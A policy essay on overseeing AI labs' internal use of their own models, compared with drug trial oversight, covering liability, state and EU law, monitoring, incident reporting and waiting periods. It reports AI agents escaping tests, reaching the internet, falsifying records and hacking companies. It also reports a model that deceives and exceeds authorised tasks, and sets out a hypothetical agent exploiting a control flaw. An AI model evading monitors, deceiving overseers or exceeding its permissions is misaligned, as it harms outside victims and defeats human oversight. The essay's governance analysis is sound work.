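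Whichever rule applies, some of the usual law does not cover internal use. People who sue over a defective drug can rely on product liability, but a lab that uses its own system has sold nothing. Ramakrishnan gives models that escape from testing as an example of harm that product liability cannot cover. Negligence can cover such harm, but not in every case. He imagines a model that repeatedly breaks into a database and damages nothing, but forces the owner to spend a lot of money on investigation and better security. Ordinary injury law gives that owner no remedy, so a court would have to create a new duty based on the computer crime statute.

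This resembles what happened to Hugging Face. In September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest group, filed the first suit over the attack, against OpenAI, under California statutes on unfair competition, data access and fraud. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the group argued that OpenAI had disabled safeguards against hacking and given its agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. It also accused the company of "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions, the same problem as in the example above. Another California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI called the suit meritless.

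The group wants a court order against further intrusions. Hugging Face's chief executive decided not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The case could therefore change how labs test their systems without settling whether an injured outsider can recover its losses.

Other victims may struggle to prove what happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that several companies may share responsibility. Internal use reduces the second problem, because the developer and the user are the same company. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts need not always understand how a system works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, that alone may be enough to show fault. This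 argument is convincing when everyone knows whose car it was, but Hugging Face needed OpenAI to tell it whose agents had attacked.

Liability can also discourage a lab from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan explains that a company's own safety research may show that it took care, but may also help a victim's lawyers prove that it knew of a danger. Drug companies face the same temptation, but they cannot sell a drug without trial results. A lab needs no permission to use its own system, so it has much less to lose by staying ignorant. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits alone are not enough, and that regulators or neutral experts have to check labs' work beforehand.

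### When the lab cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose the lab in the example is worth 1,000. A court could order it to pay for the full 50,000 in harm, but its expected loss would be only 1% of 1,000, or 10. It would skip the safeguard, just as it did when it bore 2% of the harm.

Ramakrishnan gives a similar example in dollars. A developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule is somewhat better, because extra care improves the developer's chance of persuading a jury that it acted reasonably. But he thinks no liability rule gives enough incentive to prevent harm on this scale. A lab already facing ruin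 might take larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Compulsory insurance could help, because the lab would pay before any accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports strict liability for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents, with the amount capped and the developer alone responsible. If the cap were 4,000 and the lab had to insure all of it, the premium would be 40 without the safeguard and 4 with it, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The lab would save 36 by spending 30, so it would buy the safeguard. However, the victims of a 50,000 accident would receive at most 8% of their losses.

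The insurer would also have to know that the safeguard cuts the risk from 1% to 0.1%. Car insurers can estimate such effects from millions of accidents, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. An insurer that guessed wrong might charge careful and careless labs the same premium, which would remove the incentive to use the safeguard.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that, for smaller accidents, insurance can pay victims without a long dispute about fault, but warns that people in countries with weak insurance markets may have less access to compensation. Governments could compensate victims, as some have for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. The paper questions whether public money should cover private technological risk where the public benefit is unclear. Taxpayers have a clearer reason to cover vaccine injuries, because widespread vaccination protects even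 unvaccinated people, than to insure a lab's attempt to get ahead of its rivals.

### Employees who raise the alarm

In medicine, the injured person can often report the harm. Halford's patients knew they had received injections and when their symptoms began, and some told reporters or sued. Someone harmed through an AI lab's internal system may not know the system exists. Kwon and Casper argue that employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations, so protecting them matters more in AI than in medicine.

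SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns, and to send monthly updates on any investigation. Its protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an ordinary research team who notices an agent concealing its actions might not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

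Even protected employees may fear for their careers in a small industry, much as drug company staff may be afraid to refuse to join a trial. Employees could turn to outside experts for support, but Ramakrishnan notes that many of those experts used to work at the labs and may still own shares in them.

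## How should internal AI use be monitored?

Even a well-protected employee can report only what somebody at the lab has noticed. Drug developers face stricter rules. They must notify the regulator before the first dose, submit to independent review, limit who takes the drug and report serious harm, and someone else can stop the study. Kwon and Casper draw part of this comparison, noting that drug companies send trial plans and results to the FDA before and during testing, while AI developers disclose little about internal use. The rest of the comparison between medicine's safeguards and possible ones for AI is an inference.

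### The law in December 2026

The main rules are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its voluntary code of practice. Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The two state laws are almost identical on internal use. They apply to "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also cover how the developer reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". But both laws define "deploy" as making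 a model available to a third party, so the public report on a new model is due only at release.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| Applies to internal use | Yes | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | Disputed |
| Regular reports on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | No fixed interval; updates after material changes |
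| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Terms left for the developer to interpret | "Extensively", "substantially modified" | "Extensively", "substantially modified" | "Material" change, acceptable risk |

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in these rules. The first is scope, because "extensive" use could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the lab relies on the results. The second is timing, because the rules require checks only at fixed points or when the developer decides that a system has changed enough, while the lab keeps altering it. The third is missing information, because a regulator can't ask about a system it doesn't know exists, and an internal system has no customers to complain about it or outside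 researchers to test it.

Missing information is the hardest gap to close. Even a precise definition of "extensively" would be useless to a regulator that can't find out how many people use a system. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 federal bill that would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code and models. The department could ask only the companies it already knew about, so a lab it didn't know about could run a powerful internal system for years without oversight.

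The state laws may soon change. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November his office announced next steps towards mandatory standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). US senators have also drafted a bill that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

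### Does the EU's AI Act cover a lab's own use?

The AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers internal deployment. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) argues that it mostly does. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A lab that gives a system to its staff in Dublin seems to fit this definition.

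It is less clear whether the Act covers internal use of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, because the Act applies to them only once a company has "placed them on the market". However, one of the Act's explanatory recitals treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Labs usually have to do both before a model can do much internal work, because the model needs tools and permissions.

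The best counterargument is in the same recital, which exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could reasonably claim this exemption for a system that summarises meetings, but its claim would be much weaker for one that writes the training code for its next commercial model.

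The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system goes into service. Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at a product. On this reading, a lab could claim the exemption for a model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it in isolation, but not for one that speeds up product development. The distinction is sensible, but courts need not use chemicals law to interpret the AI Act.

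Kwon and Casper reach much the same conclusion, but they rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, so they don't confirm it independently. In May 2026 Pistillo still called the question open. An American lab might also avoid the Act by keeping both the system and its output out of Europe.

Even if the Act applies, it is unclear what regulators would receive. Kwon and Casper say that the code requires a detailed report when a developer places a model on the market, and that for purely internal systems regulators mostly see a high-level description of the developer's procedures. But if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due for internal systems too. A lab and a regulator could each cite the text to support a different reading.

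### Notice before first use

Before testing a drug in humans, a developer must file an application with the FDA that identifies the drug, its contents and who will take it. No AI rule requires the same for an internal system. The closest is New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to list the company's models. California doesn't require developers to file even this company information.

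A single notice would also go out of date quickly. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* points out that staff may discover what an internal system can do through everyday use instead of scientific testing, so the lab may not know on the first day what to report.

Kwon and Casper discuss two kinds of trigger for regulation. The first depends on what the system does, such as whether the lab relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. This kind of trigger matches the danger well, but regulators would have to rely on the lab's own account. The second is a mechanical threshold, such as the total computing power the lab has used to run the system. That is easier to check, but it could apply to a harmless system that runs all day and not to a dangerous one that runs briefly.

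It would make sense to use both a short notice and a full review. A notice takes little effort, so a crude threshold is good enough to trigger it. A full review takes much more, so it should depend on the system's tasks and permissions and be repeated whenever the lab expands them.

### Independent review

The people who build a system want to use it, so someone else should judge whether it is ready. Ellen Roche's death showed that a review committee can miss a danger described in published reports. A reviewer therefore needs time, expertise and access to the evidence as well as independence.

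Both state laws require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 does not directly require any outside assessment. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they claim. Kwon and Casper are more sceptical about verification, because the state receives summaries instead of the underlying test data and they found no independent way to check those summaries.

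Stix and colleagues propose that labs extend their safety policies to internal use, test a system for scheming (secretly working against its developers) before staff use it, and set up two bodies to oversee internal deployment. How well these bodies work depends largely on who appoints their members. Staff reviewers can see more and respond faster, but their bonuses and colleagues depend on the project they are judging. The outside committee that advised Janssen on compassionate use had less reason to please the company, but Janssen kept the final decision. A lab could have staff do the daily oversight while letting outsiders read everything and report disagreements to a regulator.

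Review has to continue as the system changes. At Johns Hopkins, researchers needed approval to change the drug solution partway through the study, and did not get it. Charnock and colleagues similarly favour requiring an AI lab to file a new report whenever a change undermines its "safety case", the written argument that its use of the system is safe enough. A large jump in ability would require a full report, while after a minor update the lab could mostly reaffirm the old one. The weakness is that the lab decides whether its own argument still holds. Nuclear regulators avoid this by stationing inspectors at the plant and giving them live access to monitoring data, and Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could inspect AI labs periodically.

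### Limits on users and tasks

In Peru, a protocol allowed doses for "study-related personnel", a term vague enough to cover the president. A lab policy that lets "relevant staff" use a system for "research" is vague in the same way. Stix and colleagues recommend written policies on who may use the most advanced systems and under what conditions, with levels of access based on need and possibly security clearance.

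Charnock and colleagues propose that labs disclose roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are, and which uses are forbidden. Their examples of uses a lab might forbid include putting code into production without human approval, reading customer data unsupervised, and changing the model's own parameters. The state laws require developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft or tampering, but do not limit who may use these models or for what.

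An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. A lab that gives contractors access to its internal AI therefore adds people who may see a problem but have less protection than employees if they report it.

Limits on what an AI system can reach suit a changing system better than most of medicine's instruments do. A test result from January may be wrong by March, but a system with no internet connection in January still has none in March unless somebody adds one or the system gets around the barrier. The limits can still weaken in practice without anyone changing a rule. If a lab's experts can review 900 code changes a week and the system proposes 1,000, they review 90% of its work. If a better version proposes 4,000, the same experts review less than 23%. So one of the most useful figures on Charnock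 and colleagues' list is the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

### Keeping and reading the logs

A clinical trial records what happens to every participant. Adler proposed similar record-keeping for AI labs in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (April 2025). At a minimum, he wrote, a lab should log all internal use of its most advanced models, analyse the logs for signs of deception and follow up on worrying patterns. He expected that labs would soon also need controls that can intervene while a system is working.

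Adler thought outsiders should assume that labs could not see all their internal AI use unless the labs said otherwise. Labs have since reported more. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment and which teams handle the problems it finds, and Anthropic has shared internal documents with METR and answered METR's questions about risk. Outside testers have found gaps in labs' monitoring.

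How soon somebody reads the logs matters a great deal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet three days before they began breaking into Hugging Face. A daily review would have fallen within those three days, but a weekly review would have had a 43% chance of doing so, and a quarterly review about 3%. Quarterly summaries may help a state follow how a lab manages risk, but they are too slow to prevent an attack like this one.

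Staff who review an alert in time can still make the wrong decision. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert in June and mistakenly let the test continue. False alarms make this mistake more likely. Suppose a lab's agents do a million jobs a week, of which ten are dangerous, and an automated monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags one harmless job in 1,000. Staff would receive about 1,009 alerts a week, nine of them real. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them would take about 168 hours, or the working week of four or five people. A large lab can easily afford to hire them, but a reviewer who has already dismissed 50 false alarms that day may well dismiss the next alert even if it is real.

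Live controls could reduce damage by blocking the most dangerous actions until a person has looked at them. They would also slow the work, so a lab might reserve them for actions such as using a new password or contacting an outside server, and review everything else afterwards.

### Reports of harm

Drug developers must report suspected reactions that are both serious and unexpected. A single patient's hospital stay can be enough to require a report, even without proof that the drug caused it. These reports let a regulator connect cases that each doctor, seeing only one, might attribute to bad luck.

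The threshold for AI is much higher. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count four things as critical safety incidents:

- tampering with or theft of a model that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

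Deception is the only category of incident that can count before any harm has been done. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm.

SB 53 did not cover the July attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called that a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody died, and no known estimate put the damage near $1 billion. The agents falsified records and escaped from their test, which arguably met the law's definition of deception, but a lab's lawyers could just as easily argue that it did not.

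Shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after it first noticed suspicious activity, which would have met either deadline. The serious delay came earlier, while nobody at the company had noticed the attack. A deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that delay, and it can even give a lab a reason not to look for incidents.

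A better rule would copy medicine's lower threshold for reporting. Labs could report any time an internal system entered a computer without permission, disabled monitoring or concealed its actions, even if no harm followed. The EU's code does part of this by covering serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if the developer never releases the model, provided that the Act applies to it. Incident reports suit a system that keeps changing because they describe what it did and don't depend on an old test still being accurate.

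### The power to stop

Many drug trials have a board that reviews results as they come in and can recommend stopping. The FDA can also impose a clinical hold. Both give the decision to someone who has less to lose from a delay than the people running the study. In Peru, the board monitoring safety data gave no input, so appointing a board is not enough.

In AI, the lab itself usually decides whether to proceed. Pistillo quotes a measure in the EU's code under which signatories proceed with developing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable, but they largely define acceptable risk for themselves. The state laws rely on penalties. Davis Polk (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million per violation in California, and in New York at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's legislators had cut the maximum there from $10 million. For a company with $500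 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

Kwon and Casper suggest scaling penalties to revenue, barring a lab from releasing models until it shows that its internal use complies, or holding executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent an internal system. A lab would take a release ban seriously because it would threaten the income that pays for its research, but the ban would have less effect on a lab that planned to keep its best system internal.

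A stopping board would suit AI if the board agreed on its rules in advance. One rule might be that any unauthorised internet access halts the test until someone outside the team has reviewed it. OpenAI's staff noticed such access in May, two months before the attack. The rule would sometimes stop harmless work, and a halt would disrupt more work once hundreds of employees depend on a system. That is a good reason to practise switching the system off while people can still do their jobs without it.

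### Publication of results

Publication lets other researchers check a developer's claims and avoid repeating its mistakes, but very few expanded access programs in medicine report their results. AI laws make internal use no more transparent. California's SB 53 keeps incident reports and internal risk summaries out of public records. Those filed in New York will also be confidential, but from January 2028 the state must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined incident information. Only a handful of companies build the models these laws cover, so officials may have to leave out a lot to keep an incident anonymous.

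Charnock and colleagues propose a short public report and a fuller confidential one for regulators or trusted assessors. Both would cover capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, and the lab would update them after any significant change in its internal use, or every 90 days if that came sooner. They give priority to four items:

- which worrying behaviours the lab monitors, and how it plans to respond;
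- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones;
- which safeguards apply to internal models;
- how much of the change to its training process human experts review, and how.

Adler's logs would help a lab find out what happened, the bodies that Stix and colleagues propose would decide how to respond, and the lab would inform outsiders through the reports that Charnock and colleagues propose. The three proposals are more useful together than separately, because a report without logs would have little evidence to support it, and the public would be no better informed if nobody outside the lab could ask about the logs.

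### Trade secrets, security and cost

Labs have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because a rival could learn a lot from the tasks a lab gives its system or how it divides its computing power. Charnock and colleagues would let labs give these details to regulators first and publish them later, or publish only summaries. Both state laws already let a developer redact trade secrets from public documents if it describes what it removed and keeps the full version for five years. Regulators of drugs, banks and nuclear plants routinely handle confidential information, so secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing everything than against telling a regulator.

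Charnock and colleagues worry that if a lab reveals it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. Keeping the amount confidential would help, though rumours could create similar pressure.

The security objection is harder to answer, because a detailed account of a monitoring system could help a thief, or an AI system itself, to avoid it. Charnock and colleagues argue that a lab can usually describe safely how it trains a model to behave, but should fully describe the specific safeguards that catch violations only to trusted outsiders. But a regulator that held records of every lab's weaknesses would become an attractive target. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive documents at the lab and taking away only their own conclusions.

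Charnock and colleagues did not estimate how much money or staff time their proposal would require. They expect most of the burden to come at the start, when a lab has to list its internal models and set up a way to report on them, and less afterwards, because labs already write similar documents for public models. That is plausible for large companies. Small developers could struggle, which is a reason to keep a revenue threshold, although a small company's system could do just as much damage as a large one's. Frequent reporting might also encourage labs to rush their reports, or to avoid looking closely at their own practices for fear of having to disclose what they find.

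### One system, from first use to first incident

Suppose a large lab with offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin finishes training a system on 1 March 2027, and 20 researchers start using it to write training code. The lab has already filed its New York disclosure statement, which does not mention the system. The lab decides that use by 20 people is not "extensive" and puts off reviewing its safeguards.

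Under oversight modeled on medicine's, the lab would first send regulators a short notice describing the system, its tasks and any safeguards that staff have turned off. An outside reviewer would read the test results. The system could propose changes to the code but could not make them or use the internet, and the lab would log everything the system did.

By 5 April, 2,000 employees are using the system, some of them in Dublin, and the lab has retrained it on the company's own code. This is extensive use by any ordinary definition, so the lab reviews its safeguards and includes the result in its next quarterly summary. Its lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies. One team then asks to connect the system to the internet so it can download software.

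Under current law, the lab can agree unless its own framework forbids it. Under the stricter arrangement, the request would trigger a new review. The reviewer might let only that team access a short list of sites, with an automated control that blocks everything else.

On 20 April an agent finds a flaw in the control and a password in an old file. It uses them to enter a supplier's server and copy data that would help it finish its task. Nobody is hurt, but the supplier will have to spend $2 million on investigation and repairs. The monitor raises an alert, and an employee reads it the next morning.

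If the incident counts as critical, the lab must tell New York by 24 April and California by 6 May. It probably does not count, because the damage is 0.2% of the $1 billion threshold and the lab can say that the agent broke a rule without deceiving anyone. In that case neither deadline applies, and neither state's reporting rule requires the lab to tell the supplier.

Under the stricter arrangement, unauthorised entry to any computer would have to be reported, whatever the damage. On 21 April, the stopping rule would halt every agent with internet access, and the team could not restart them without the outside reviewer's agreement. The lab would call the supplier the same day, and its next public report would briefly describe the flaw so that other labs could check for it. The supplier would still have lost data and money, but it would know within a day who had broken in. By comparison, OpenAI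 disclosed its role ten days after its agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

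## May a lab use a system that it will not release?

A lab could follow every monitoring rule drawn from medicine and still keep its best system to itself for years. Drug companies rarely have a reason to do that, because they earn little from a drug until patients can buy it. An AI lab can profit from a system it never sells by using it to help build the next one. In late 2026 several writers, including the head of Anthropic, debated whether labs should be free to use unreleased systems this way.

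### A waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI development should slow down but not stop, and outlined a possible law to slow it. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and the government could block either step if the danger to the public was unacceptable. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones.

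Labs already use models for routine parts of building new ones, such as writing code that filters data. Amodei worries about models that build their own successors without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks may soon be possible. Under his proposal, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

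Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presented the difference as a sign of investor pressure on labs. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

The effect of a wait depends on how often a lab finishes a better model. Suppose it finishes one every 60 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers use the previous model 23% of the time. With a 60-day wait, they always use the previous model, and with a 90-day wait, they are two models behind half the time.

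Research continues during a wait, so each wait delays progress by less than its own length. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delays are two weeks and four weeks. These estimates are very uncertain and assume that labs apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

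Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, since Anthropic's other research continued. Both could be right, because Amodei was describing the effect on Anthropic's position against competitors and Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive.

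Some critics want development to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at the 14-day offer. He imagined that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of full self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because work would continue during each wait.

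A wait can cover more than AI research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that a lab register a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor. For at least 10 days afterwards, and perhaps eventually 90, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for example if the lab needed a corrected model to counter a harmful one. Anthropic's 14-day wait is longer than the proposed minimum, but it restricts only research aimed at more capable models.

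### Release first

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports a waiting period but wants the public to have the model during that period. Eight days earlier, Brinton had proposed in *If it's not safe for the public* that labs use only publicly released models for their own research, though he acknowledged that this alone would not slow development enough.

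| Proposal | What a lab could not yet do with a new model | When it could |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's suggested law | Use it to improve future models | After 60 to 90 days at first |
| Anthropic's experiment | Use it to improve future models | After 14 days |
| annawang | Use it for anything except safety testing | After at least 10 days |
| Patel | Use it to build its successor | After 90 days of public use |
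| Brinton | Use it for internal research and development | Once it is public |

Release would help find faults, because customers try things that a lab's own testers do not think of, and independent researchers can publish what goes wrong. It would also show the public and governments how fast AI is improving. Patel adds that release would make it harder for one company to gain enormous power with a system nobody else has. Brinton thinks the delay before release intensifies the race between labs, presumably because rivals fear systems they cannot see.

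Brinton calculated that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about five points on the company's capability index, or about two months of progress at the recent rate of 28.8 points a year. Patel expects the gap to grow because preparing a release slows down research, and because sales may come to matter less than reaching superintelligence first. Before a release, a lab has to build filters, deal with lawyers and cloud companies, and train the model for tasks its own researchers hardly need, such as designing slides. According to figures that Patel took from an investment fund's leaked letter, quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Anthropic's own staff and systems account for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

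Patel mainly argues that a lab which cannot trust a model with customers should trust it even less to build its successor. A model that is careless with one customer does limited damage, but one that poisons training data or weakens security controls can make every later model more dangerous. He compares a lab that keeps such a model for its own research to an owner who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby.

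His rule would not require a lab to sell every ability a model has. The lab could block the public version from helping with weapons, cyberattacks or even advanced AI research, so Anthropic could use Mythos for research once Fable had been public for 90 days. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February, but Fable 5 didn't come out until June, so under his rule they would have had to wait until September at the earliest.

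But a public version that refuses more tasks provides less evidence about the version inside the lab. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had secretly limited how useful Fable 5 was for AI research, and changed the policy after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". If a release with hidden limits satisfied the rule, a lab could use a model to build its successor even though no outsider had ever seen the model do that kind of work.

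AdamYedidia found most of Patel's case convincing but doubted that a trouble-free release would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successors. That doubt is reasonable, because a customer's chatbot cannot reach the lab's training code and so has no opportunity to tamper with it. The rule might also encourage labs to rush, since each day cut from safety checks before release would bring their research forward by a day.

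### The case for keeping some systems internal

A lab knows who its employees are and can record what they ask a model to do. It knows far less about members of the public, some of whom will keep rephrasing a forbidden request until the model complies. If one of them gets enough help to make a biological weapon, withdrawing the model will not undo the harm. Anthropic had similar worries about cyberattacks when it limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing's partners and a few outside testers.

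The number of users matters even if the safeguards are the same. Suppose a monitor blocks 99.9% of harmful requests. If the public makes 100,000 such requests a year, about 100 will get through. If employees make ten, there is about a 1% chance that any will get through. A monitor can therefore be too weak for millions of strangers and still be good enough for a small, known staff. So Patel goes too far in saying that the problems a lab must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before a model builds its successor.

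This argument holds only if labs monitor their staff. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written papers with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Without monitoring, an employee who carries out an attack is easier to identify afterwards than an anonymous customer, but no easier to stop.

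A company may also benefit from announcing that its model is too dangerous to sell. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that Anthropic called for a pause in AI development two months after it withheld Mythos, and days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Sceptics saw this as a business strategy. Their suspicion does not refute Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview, because the model could find serious software flaws, but it suggests that somebody other than the seller should confirm such claims.

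### Two different dangers

The two sides often argue about different dangers. People who want to keep powerful models internal mostly fear that criminals would misuse them, while Patel mostly fears what the models would do on their own.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any customer asking them to. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal tests and hacked companies. Restricting access to trusted employees does little about this danger, which depends on how many agents are running and what they can reach. If each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack had tried once to get past the monitor that catches 99.9% of attempts, there would have been a 50% chance that at least one succeeded, assuming the monitor's failures are independent. But agents that exchange messages can share a successful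 trick, in which case far more might have escaped.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that testing before release is standard for products such as cars and toys, whose main risk is to the consumer. But an AI system can do serious damage before it has any consumers. Anthropic accepts this in principle. It told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves".

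By inference, the right course depends on both dangers:

| | The system reliably does what its developers intend | The system may deceive people or exceed its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Criminals would gain little from it** | Internal use and release are both reasonable | Use it only for safety research |
| **Criminals would gain a lot from it** | Internal use is safer than full release | Use it only for safety research, with strong protection against theft |

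The case for keeping a system internal is therefore strong when criminals could do great harm with it but the system itself behaves well. The lab has to show that the system behaves well, which will be harder with more capable models. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

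These faults are in the model's behavior, so choosing its users carefully would not correct them. An employee is no better protected than a customer against a model that misleads its users, and the employee may have given it access to far more important systems.

After OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1, it was unclear whether its staff would keep using the model, and no state law required the company to tell the public. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.1 had written some of the code or data used to train Astra, the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 could have reached customers through the new model.

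Patel's and Brinton's rules would have kept GPT-6.1 out of such work for as long as it remained unreleased. A waiting period alone would not have done so, because even if a 90-day wait had started on 28 September, the day Reuters published its report, it would end on 27 December whether or not anyone had fixed the model. Amodei's suggested law would have to rely on the government's power to block internal use. Lifland expects disputes over when officials should use that power, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature, but still prefers government control to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

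Even a strict rule should let OpenAI run GPT-6.1 for safety research, so that researchers can find out why it deceives people.

### Restricted distribution

Regulators can allow a dangerous drug to be sold under strict controls, instead of banning it or treating it like any other drug. Natalizumab, the drug Frederick Baron wanted, returned to the market this way. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, decades after the drug had caused severe birth defects. Only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Since 2007 US law has given the FDA clear authority to require such controls.

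They also make useful drugs harder to get. Patients taking clozapine, a treatment for schizophrenia, had to have regular blood tests because the drug can dangerously lower white blood cell counts. In 2025 the FDA ended the program that enforced the tests because it had concluded that the program was no longer necessary and that ending it would improve access.

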